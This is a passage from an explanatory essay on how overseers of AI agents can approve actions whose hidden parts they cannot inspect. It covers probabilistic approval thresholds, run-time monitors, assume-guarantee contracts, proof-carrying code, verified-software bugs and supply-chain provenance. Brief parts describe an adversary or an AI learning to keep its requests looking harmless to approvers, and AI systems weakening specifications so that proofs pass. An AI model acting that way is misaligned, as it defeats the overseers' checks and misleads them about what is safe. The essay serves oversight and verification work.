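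Let *b* be the benefit if the action is harmless, *h* the loss if it is harmful, and *p* the probability of harm given everything in the view. Count refusal as zero. Approving is then worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *ph* on average, which is positive when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

Suppose a successful cleanup is worth 1 unit, a disaster loses 999, and refusing is worth 0. Approving blindly is then better than refusing only if the chance of harm is below 1/1000. If the chance is 1%, approving blindly is worth 0.99 − 9.99 = −9 on average, so refusing is better, even though the cleanup would go well 99 times out of 100. With a perfect check, the overseer can approve in the 99% of cases where the check finds no harm and refuse in the rest. This is worth 0.99 on average minus the value lost by checking, so it is better than both blind approval and refusal if that loss is less than 0.99.

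| Chance of harm | Blind approval | Refusal | Perfect check, before its cost | Most the check is worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −9.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9999 | about 0.10 |

The last column compares the check with the better of the other two options. Checking is most useful at the threshold, where the overseer would otherwise have no reason to prefer approval or refusal. The check rarely changes the decision when harm is much less likely than that, and mostly confirms a refusal when harm is much more likely.

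Real checks miss some harmful actions. Suppose a safe action is worth 1, a harmful one −999, and refusing 0. If the chance of harm is 1% and a check never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful action in ten, approving whatever passes is worth 0.99 − 0.999 = −0.009 on average. That is slightly worse than refusing everything, even before counting the resources the check uses. With these stakes, a check is useful only if it catches more than 90% of harmful actions.

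An approval under this rule isn't sound in the sense defined earlier, because a company that follows the rule knowingly accepts some harm. Under the rule, the company approves an action with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm. Over 10,000 such approvals, it should expect about five disasters, with a total loss of 4,995 units, and a total benefit of 9,995 units. The company gains overall, but a customer whose records disappeared in one of the five disasters may not accept that as a justification. As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches zero and the rule becomes almost as strict as the cautious procedure.

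Mistakes about the size of the loss, such as Grigorev's mistake about his backups, matter as much as mistakes about its probability. If good backups reduced the loss from 999 to 9, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 10%, and a 1% risk would look acceptable.

### Missing situations, doubtful probabilities and adversaries

The cautious procedure fails when the true situation isn't on the list. Someone preparing Knight's installation could well have listed the possibility that one server lacked the new code, but probably not that such a server would start Power Peg. A shield built on that list would have allowed the installation and made everyone unjustifiably confident in it. Adding a general entry for "something we haven't thought of" doesn't help much, because almost any action could be harmful in such a situation, so the overseer would have to refuse nearly everything.

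The probabilistic rule can work when the situations are somewhat vague, but it needs a believable value for *p*, which is hard to get when the threshold is low. The overseer who approved clean.sh every Friday for a year saw 52 runs without incident. If the weeks are independent and alike, those runs rule out a chance of harm above about 5.6% at 95% confidence, which is 56 times the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the risk is below the threshold would take about 3,000 clean runs, or nearly 58 years of Fridays. Even then, the record would be weak evidence about the first Friday after someone changes the settings.

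An adversary undermines the probabilistic rule more thoroughly. An attacker who controls the hidden component and knows which requests the overseer approves can keep the view ordinary while making the hidden part harmful. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to *p*, because the risk depends on the approval rule itself. Something similar can happen without an attacker if an AI learns from approvals that reward whatever looks fine in the view. The cautious procedure doesn't use frequencies, so it is more reliable here, but only if its list includes everything the attacker could do. If the attacker could have put anything in the script, an overseer who hasn't read it has to assume it is the worst possible script.

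### What a monitor can stop while a program runs

With the procedures above, the overseer decides before the action starts. A run-time monitor checks the program as it runs and halts it just before a forbidden step. A monitor at the database could stop clean.sh when it first tried to delete a customer's order. Nobody would need to know beforehand what the script contained or where "staging" pointed.

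Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if each run of a program can be judged by itself, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, to enforce "send no messages after reading a file", the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet.

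A monitor cannot, however, exactly enforce the policy "reveal nothing about the secret file". Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on all messages after reading a file, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

Some safety properties are also impossible for a monitor to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop a program, but it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this precise in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as supervisory control theory does. One of their example policies forbids logins for at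 least three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. Another requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor can't enforce that policy because the passing of time violates it, and the monitor can't block that.

An overseer has the same difficulty with the nightly job. If the monitor can block the job, it can wait to see whether the test database is empty; otherwise, it has to stop the script before the script empties the tables.

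Schneider's monitors also depend on conditions that someone has to verify. The monitor must be able to halt the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The policy's author must identify every way of performing a forbidden action, including low-level ones. A database monitor that checks only for deleted rows would miss a script that removes the whole table.

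## How does formal verification vouch for one part without the rest?

The cautious procedure needs a list of every state the hidden components could be in, and nobody can write that list for a large system. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a program meets a written specification. This divides the problem, because someone can prove that one part behaves properly as long as its surroundings meet a stated condition, while someone else makes sure that they do. An overseer approving that part then needs to know whether the condition holds, but not how the rest of the system works. The impossibility result for identical views still applies, since an overseer who can't tell whether the condition holds is guessing.

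### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

The basic statement in this kind of proof is the Hoare triple, {*P*} *S* {*Q*}. It means that if the *precondition* *P* is true when program *S* starts, the *postcondition* *Q* will be true if *S* finishes. The two conditions form a contract. If the precondition is false, the program can do anything without breaking the contract.

A contract for clean.sh might have the precondition "'staging' names the test database" and the postcondition "the script has deleted no customer's order". Proving this contract requires reading the script but not the settings, and anyone who then relies on it has to check only the settings.

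Contracts also show whether one step meets the next step's requirements. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the standard rule that when two programs run in sequence, the first program's postcondition must imply the second's precondition. Suppose the nightly job requires the test database to contain every record from the last thirty days. If clean.sh guarantees to delete only older records, it meets that requirement. If it guarantees only to spare customers' orders, it may not, because an empty test database would satisfy that guarantee. Someone comparing the two contracts could find this mismatch without reading either program's code.

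### Assumptions that must hold throughout

A precondition covers only the moment when a program starts. If clean.sh looks up "staging" again for each table, a colleague could redirect the name halfway through. Computer scientists therefore extended contracts to programs that interact with their surroundings while they run. Misra and Chandy published a proof rule for communicating processes in 1981, Jones described specifications of this kind in 1983, and Pnueli (1984), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, gave a more general rule. The method is known as *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Its simplest rule has two premises:

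- Part *M*₁ guarantees *G* whenever *A* holds.
- Part *M*₂ always guarantees *A*.

The two parts together then guarantee *G*.

In the clean.sh case, *M*₁ is the script, *A* is "'staging' is not the live database", and *G* is "the script deletes no customer's order". A reviewer establishes the first premise by showing that every deletion in the script goes to whichever database "staging" refers to. *M*₂ is whatever controls which database that is. A settings service that rejects any attempt to point "staging" at the live database satisfies the second premise, but a settings file that anyone can edit does not, even if it is correct today.

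The rule establishes only *G*. The proof would still be correct if the script emptied the test database and the nightly job then ruined the reference dataset, since no customer would lose an order.

Abadi and Lamport stress that *A* is an assumption about the surroundings, not a constraint on them. In their example, a system's specification assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The system can't stop the user from doing this, so the assumption means only that correct behaviour isn't guaranteed if it happens. Similarly, an overseer who writes "approved provided 'staging' is not live" has done nothing to protect the live database.

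The assumption can be much simpler than the part it describes. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and a second process subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. If the first process copies *b* and then subtracts the copy in a separate step, it could subtract an outdated value, but only if *b* changes in between. The process is correct as long as *b* stays the same while *a* is larger, and the second process never changes *b* at such times. A reviewer of the first process needs that one fact about the second and can ignore the rest of its code.

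Someone still has to find the right assumption. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002) described a way to compute it and tried it on part of the software for an experimental NASA Mars rover. Given a model of a component and a property it should satisfy, their tool reports whether the component is safe in all surroundings, in none, or under a particular assumption. This assumption is the weakest possible, meaning it excludes only surroundings that could cause a violation.

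Suppose an overseer has read clean.sh and knows that it deletes only old records. The weakest assumption is then that either "staging" points to the test database or the credential can't delete from the live one. This holds in six of the eight remaining situations, while requiring "staging" to point to the test database would allow the command in only four. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also suggest monitoring the assumption at run time, so that a warning can be raised when the surroundings stop satisfying it.

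### When each part relies on the other

Two parts often need assumptions about each other, so the guarantee for each depends on the guarantee for the other. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this circularity as a known source of unsound reasoning, but Abadi and Lamport worked out conditions under which such circular arguments are valid.

One of their examples has two variables, *c* and *d*, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. The first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. The circular conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is true. If we replace "is always 0" with "eventually becomes 1", each process still meets its contract, since it would copy a 1 if one ever appeared. But the circular conclusion that both variables eventually become 1 is false,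 because neither process makes the first change.

The difference is whether a violation happens at a definite moment. If one of the variables stopped being 0, there would be a first change, and the process that made it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which the contracts rule out. A failure to reach 1 doesn't happen at any particular moment, so the same argument can't exclude it. Similarly, if a cleanup waits for a backup to finish and the backup waits for the cleanup, neither starts, even though each would finish if the other did.

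In a 1993 paper, Abadi and Lamport proved that such circular reasoning is valid, subject to some technical conditions, if the assumptions are safety properties, the only kind of policy Schneider's monitors can enforce. The guarantees can still include statements about what eventually happens.

The contract must also specify how long *G* has to hold. If it requires *G* to hold for the whole run only when *A* does, the script could delete customers' orders on Monday without breaking the contract, provided someone redirected "staging" on Tuesday. Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper fixes this by requiring the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Without the extra step, *c* and *d* could both change to 1 at the same instant without either process breaking its contract.

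In an organisation, the more likely problem is that people rely on assumptions nobody has guaranteed. The reviewer of clean.sh may assume that the settings team keeps "staging" away from the live database, while the settings team assumes that script reviewers keep destructive scripts away from "staging". Each side has a reason for its approval, but neither has agreed to do what the other relies on.

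### Checking a proof instead of trusting its author

An overseer who relies on a contract also needs grounds to believe that the part meets it. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, devised a way to get these grounds from a producer whom the overseer doesn't trust. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already shown how an operating system's kernel, its privileged core, could use the method to accept outside programs. It works as follows:

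1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each, with preconditions and postconditions for calls between the program and its host.
2. The producer derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
3. The recipient derives the formula again from the program it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
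4. If the check succeeds, the recipient can run the program repeatedly without further checks.

If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check will normally fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program, which makes a proof different from evidence about who built a component. Necula points out that even trusted people make mistakes. The recipient still has to trust the proof checker and its own policy.

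The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a hand-written machine-code program that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A program that always returned 0 would also pass. That is acceptable for a policy meant to protect the host's memory, but the proof doesn't show an overseer that the program adds correctly.

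*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, that no action should run unless a formal check has shown it to be safe. An agent asking to run clean.sh could attach a proof that the script deletes only from the database that "staging" names. The gate could check the proof without trusting the agent. It would still have to look up where "staging" points, because a proof about the script can't establish what a settings file contains.

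### Ariane 501 and the earlier rocket's flight path

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the guidance units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4. One function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so the value no longer fitted.

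Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, after reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value on Ariane 5.

The error stopped the active guidance unit, whose specification required the processor to shut down after any such fault. The backup had failed moments earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The function that failed wasn't needed after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running into the flight so that an interrupted countdown could restart quickly, but Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence.

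In contract terms, the conversion had a precondition that its input would fit into 16 bits. The engineers had agreed on the assumption behind this precondition, but the Board found that the volume of documentation had obscured it from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements, so the supplier, which tested the unit rigorously against those requirements, didn't test it with the flight path either. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

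It also recommended that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its operating limits. Someone could then have compared the declared limits with the planned flight path without reading the code. An overseer who asked only whether the software had worked before would have received a true and reassuring yes, but would not have learned whether the planned flight path was within those limits.

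### What seL4's proofs assume

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of seL4, lists the assumptions behind the machine-checked proof of this small operating-system kernel, which keeps programs separate from one another. The proof covers the kernel's C code and, on some processors, the machine code produced from it. The developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a proper initial state, and that the hardware works as their model predicts.

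The proof that secrets can't leak assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could pass. This is known to be false, because the model leaves out timing, such as how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid for the channels it covers.

The list helps an overseer recognise when a change elsewhere would undermine the proof. For example, some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. Suppose an agent asks to install a driver for one of them. The kernel's code stays the same and its proof still passes, but a faulty driver could make the device overwrite the kernel. The developers therefore require these drivers to be formally verified for the proof to still apply.

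Publishing a list of assumptions doesn't show that they are true. The developers point out that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to validate those by other means. seL4's overview of its proofs adds that the guarantees differ between platforms and configurations, and that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

### Sixteen bugs around verified code

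*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs, none in the complicated protocols that coordinate the servers.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |
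| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each network read to return a whole request and failed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make incorrect programs pass |
| Specifications | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three verified systems, which is good evidence for verification because they found many in even mature unverified systems. The 16 bugs they did find in the verified systems were mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The components at this boundary were typically only a few hundred lines long, so an overseer with limited time should probably start there. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these components detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However,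 they studied only three verified systems, all research prototypes, and did not look for faults in the operating system or hardware.

One of the shim bugs came from memory use, which the proof did not cover. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests and tried to catch up, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed another server, even though the function's logic was correct.

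The specification bugs are harder for an overseer to spot because the verifier reports success. One of the systems, IronFleet, contained code to detect duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't require this protection, and that their definition of correctness didn't include it. But if an agent had proposed those seven lines, an overseer who relied on the verifier would have approved a change that could make a server carry out a request twice.

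Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a maker of formally verified software. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true, since a library can contain both verified and unverified code.

### Proofs written by AI

Verification used to be rare mainly because people had to write the proofs. AI models can now write many of them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on writing verified programs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, three languages that support machine-checked proofs. DafnyBench, an older benchmark described in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), tests whether models can fill in missing proof steps in 782 programs.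 The best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Those figures are already old, and by September 2026 Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, describes how a colleague had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and decompressing the result returns the original data. Claude added the size limit as a precondition to make the proof easier.

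This theorem is useful but narrower than "the library is correct". A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed, but a program that opens uploaded files has to handle whatever people send.

A developer then tested the library and wrote up the results in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). A Claude agent ran more than 105 million automated tests on it, many with malformed input, after the developer had removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find two faults outside it:

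- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, miscalculated the memory needed for an extremely large array. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, the total exceeded the largest number the computer could represent, and the result wrapped round to about 23 bytes. The program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved.
- The part of lean-zip that opens archives accepted whatever size a file's header gave for its contents. An absurdly large figure made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

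A 156-byte file with a false size could trigger either fault. De Moura argues that if every component has a proof against a shared specification, the combined system is correct by construction. That is true when the specification covers what the components pass to each other, as in the assume-guarantee rule. Here, the archive code passed an unchecked number from an untrusted file to the runtime, and no contract limited its value.

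The proof checker is also a hidden component. In July 2026, someone published a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. According to a notice on Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel, which checks each proof step, and an independent checker accepted it. Three days later, a developer traced the result to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits reported another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and allowed a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These exploits give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith, but they matter more to an approval gate that accepts proofs from untrusted producers, who may look for such bugs. The gate's operator needs to keep the checker up to date and, ideally, use more than one.

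### Specifications that prove too little

If an AI writes both the program and its specification, it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. For a lower-case letter, the postcondition required only that the result be a capital letter, not that it be the matching one. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification, and it also accepted an empty one that any result would satisfy.

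Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a published method to write Dafny programs for a standard set of short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the proof established basic properties such as termination but not that the program did its job. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

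The last figure exaggerates the problem, because a good postcondition written directly into the program would not count. The model was also imitating an example with no postcondition, so the results don't show what it would do if asked for one. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of a single "verified" score, not the method that produced the programs. In a second experiment with their own system, every verified program had to refer to the separate specification, yet between 11% and 15% still failed hidden tests. They treat this as only a rough sign that some specifications missed the requirement, because a failed test can have other causes.

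*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that the usual verification tools show that a program satisfies its specification but offer little help in deciding whether the specification captures what people wanted. With agents, a user's ordinary request also has to be translated into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation usually produces well-formed rules but often gets their meaning wrong, and warns that verification built on them can give false assurance.

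An overseer can test a specification without understanding the proof by breaking the program on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues did this with a seven-line change, and they built a tool that makes such changes automatically. For clean.sh, the overseer could replace "delete records over thirty days old" with "delete everything" and run the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the script, the proof did not cover which records the script deletes. The overseer can also check whether the postcondition rejects some wrong results. Neither test can show that the specification is complete, because both depend on someone thinking of the right mistake.

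### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal guarantees from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach uses a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. They argue that developers should have to provide such a guarantee for systems above a certain level of risk or capability.

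In assume-guarantee terms, the world model is the assumption *A*. The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough, especially when an action's effects depend on how people respond. A strong proof doesn't make up for a doubtful model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%, ten times the threshold in the earlier example of weighing a cleanup against a disaster.

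Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as the shields described earlier do, rather than predict exactly what will happen. It also needs to cover only the task people use the AI for. If observations begin to contradict the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler system that is known to be safe.

This reply is convincing for some tasks. For clean.sh, a world model would need to cover a few databases, settings, credentials and scheduled jobs, and the company could probably build one. Building one for the false homicide tip would be much harder, because the harm depended on what investigators did with the message. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out almost every message.

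Handing over control also requires a safe alternative and enough time to use it. Ariane's guidance units could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult. When the action is deleting something or sending a message, the monitor may not detect that the model was wrong until the action is complete.

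## What does a signed record of a dependency's origin prove?

A package is a bundle of ready-made code, and most packages are in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An agent can add one by writing a single line in a project file, and that line may bring in dozens of further packages that the first one needs. No overseer reads all of that code. Many registries can now supply an attestation, a signed statement about how someone made or checked a piece of software, though few of the packages that programmers install come with one. An attestation helps an overseer distinguish a package that came out of the project's own build system from one that an attacker uploaded under the project's name, even though the two look the same in a diff.

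### Hashes, signatures and build records

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string, called the file's *digest*, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. If a downloaded file has the expected digest, it is identical to the expected file. Package managers usually keep a lockfile, which records the digest of every package a project uses. But if an agent chose the package and wrote its digest into the lockfile in the same change, a match shows only that later installations will get the same file, not that the agent picked the right one.

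A *digital signature* ties a digest to whoever holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A thief who steals the secret key can also sign. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. An automated build job proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, signs the package and adds an entry to a public log. According to Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), the certificate names the code repository, the workflow file (the script that builds and publishes releases) and the branch or tag. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm introduced such attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, and they identify who built a package but not which registry delivered it.

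Many of these attestations use a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement contains the digests of the files it describes, the type of claim and the claim itself, which might be a test result, a vulnerability scan or a record of the build. The build record, called *provenance*, identifies the builder, the source code and the build settings. A project can also publish an in-toto layout, which lists the steps in making a release, who may perform each one, and which outputs must pass unchanged to the next step.

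A *software bill of materials* is a simpler record that lists the components inside a piece of software, with their versions. It is mainly useful after something goes wrong, when a company needs to know quickly where it has installed a bad version.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public standard that grades how far a consumer can rely on provenance. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

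- L0 requires nothing.
- L1 requires provenance, which can reveal honest mistakes, such as building from a commit (a saved version of the code) that is missing from the public repository. Anyone can forge it.
- L2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the provenance. If someone alters the package after the build, it no longer matches.
- L3 also requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing secrets out of reach of the build's own steps.

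These levels describe the build, not the code that goes into it. Version 1.2 of the standard therefore has a separate source track, which covers how a project created each revision of its code. Under SLSA, the repository's owner chooses that process, and consumers decide whether it is good enough for them.

### One added package, four checks

Suppose the agent from the earlier example changes clean.sh to use a hypothetical npm package, oldrows 2.4.1, which selects records more than thirty days old. The company's approval gate downloads the package and its provenance before anyone runs the new code.

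The gate first computes the file's digest and compares it with the digests in the lockfile and the provenance. This ensures the other checks apply to this file, not a different one with the same name.

It then verifies the signature and compares the builder's identity with the repository and workflow that the company expects for oldrows. The company has to get that expectation from a source other than the provenance, because anybody can obtain valid provenance for a package built from their own repository. The expectation also has to be specific about the parts of the identity that should stay the same between releases, but not about those that routinely change. Santos-Grueiro looked at 165 packages with at least two signed releases and found that a rule requiring an unchanged certificate identity would have raised an alert for 75.8% of them, largely because the identity includes the branch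 or tag, which often changes with each release. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

Next, the gate checks that the recorded commit exists in the expected repository and, if the project supplies source attestations, that someone reviewed it. The builder may have used slightly different source code from that commit. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found releases whose workflow had edited the source and committed the edits before publishing, while the provenance named the earlier commit that had triggered the workflow.

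Finally, the gate applies the company's policy, which might require L2 provenance, no known vulnerabilities and a release at least a day old. SLSA (2026) stresses that provenance is only evidence, and someone still has to decide which evidence is good enough.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The gate has the file that the lockfile and provenance describe | Whether the agent chose the right package |
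| Builder identity | The expected workflow's identity signed the provenance | Whether someone else's code was running inside that workflow |
| Source revision | The provenance names a commit in the expected repository | Whether that code is harmless, and whether the workflow edited it |
| Policy | The evidence meets the company's rules | Anything the rules don't mention |

All four checks could pass even if an accidental bug makes oldrows read 3/12 as 12 March when the database means 3 December, and so delete last week's records. To conclude from the checks that the code is harmless, the company has to assume that the people behind oldrows publish only harmless code and that their builder did what they told it to. It may have better grounds for those assumptions than for judging the code directly, but they are still assumptions. The gate also has to repeat the checks for every package that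 oldrows depends on.

### Rebuilding a package to check the builder

One way to rely less on the builder is to build the package again somewhere else and compare the results. A build is *reproducible* if the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Solarin and colleagues point out that an outsider also has to find out what these were, and they call a package *verifiable* only if public information is enough to do so.

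They tried this on 34,005 packages from four registries: npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Among packages without provenance, their software completed a rebuild for 49.1% of the PyPI sample and 74.7% of the Crates.io sample, with npm and RubyGems in between. Of the completed rebuilds, 52.9% matched the published package on npm and 87.4% on Crates.io, even when they ignored differences such as timestamps and documentation. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 27% for npm and 65% for Crates.io. The rates across whole registries are presumably lower, since the samples left out packages with no link to a public repository.

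A failed match usually has a harmless cause. When Solarin and colleagues traced the causes in 134 packages, the most common was that the original build had used a different version of some tool. A gate that rejected every package it couldn't rebuild would block most npm packages, nearly all of them harmless. Packages with provenance were much easier to verify, but mainly because their projects had tidier build practices. On the same set of packages, using the recorded information instead of guessing raised the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

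### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Rebuilding also relies on the compiler, the program that turns readable source code into something a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, imagined altering a compiler in two ways. It would add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program, and it would add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and they would still survive in every later version. Someone could read the source code of both programs, find nothing wrong, rebuild them and still end up with the secret password.

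If several people rebuild a package with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted result, so their agreement is misleading. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, however carefully they read its source.

David A. Wheeler's reply, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second compiler to test a suspect one. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code, and *T* a different compiler for the same language. *X*(*s*) is the program that a compiler *X* produces from *s*.

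1. Confirm that *A* reproduces itself, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*.
2. Compile the source with the other compiler to get *B* = *T*(*s*). *B* won't be identical to *A*, because *T* generates different machine code, but it should behave as *s* describes.
3. Compile the source again with the result to get *C* = *B*(*s*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* is unaltered, then *A* and *B* are two versions of the same program. Given the same input, they must produce the same output, so *C* = *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's alterations, it copies them into its own output, but *B* has none to copy, so *C* differs from *A*.

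The argument assumes that the compilation has no random element and that *T* doesn't contain the same trap. *T* can be slow or have unrelated flaws, as long as they don't affect this compilation. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler. He also showed that the method detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

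Wheeler's method still requires trust, but an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways to defeat it. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but malicious source code would also produce a match.

### The XZ release archives

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become a maintainer. The backdoor's main code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The build instructions that unpacked it and inserted it into the finished library were only in the release archives that Linux distributors download. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded this library, and the backdoor would have let the holder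 of a secret key run commands there. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions.

A digest check would have passed because everyone downloaded the same archive, and a signature check would have passed because Jia Tan was a maintainer. A bill of materials would have correctly listed XZ 5.6.1, but that would not have helped anyone until people knew this version was compromised.

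A policy requiring L2 provenance would have blocked the malicious XZ archives, but also the project's legitimate releases, because both came from the maintainer rather than a hosted build platform. If the project had used such a platform to build its archives directly from the repository, the extra instructions would have had to appear in the repository, where anyone could see them. An in-toto layout requiring the archive's files to match the repository could also have exposed them. But archives of this kind normally include build files that software generates at release time, so a reviewer would have seen several harmless differences alongside the harmful one.

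Rebuilding the library from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. A source attestation showing that a second person had approved every commit might not have helped much either, because that person would have seen unreadable test files, which are normal in a compression project.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

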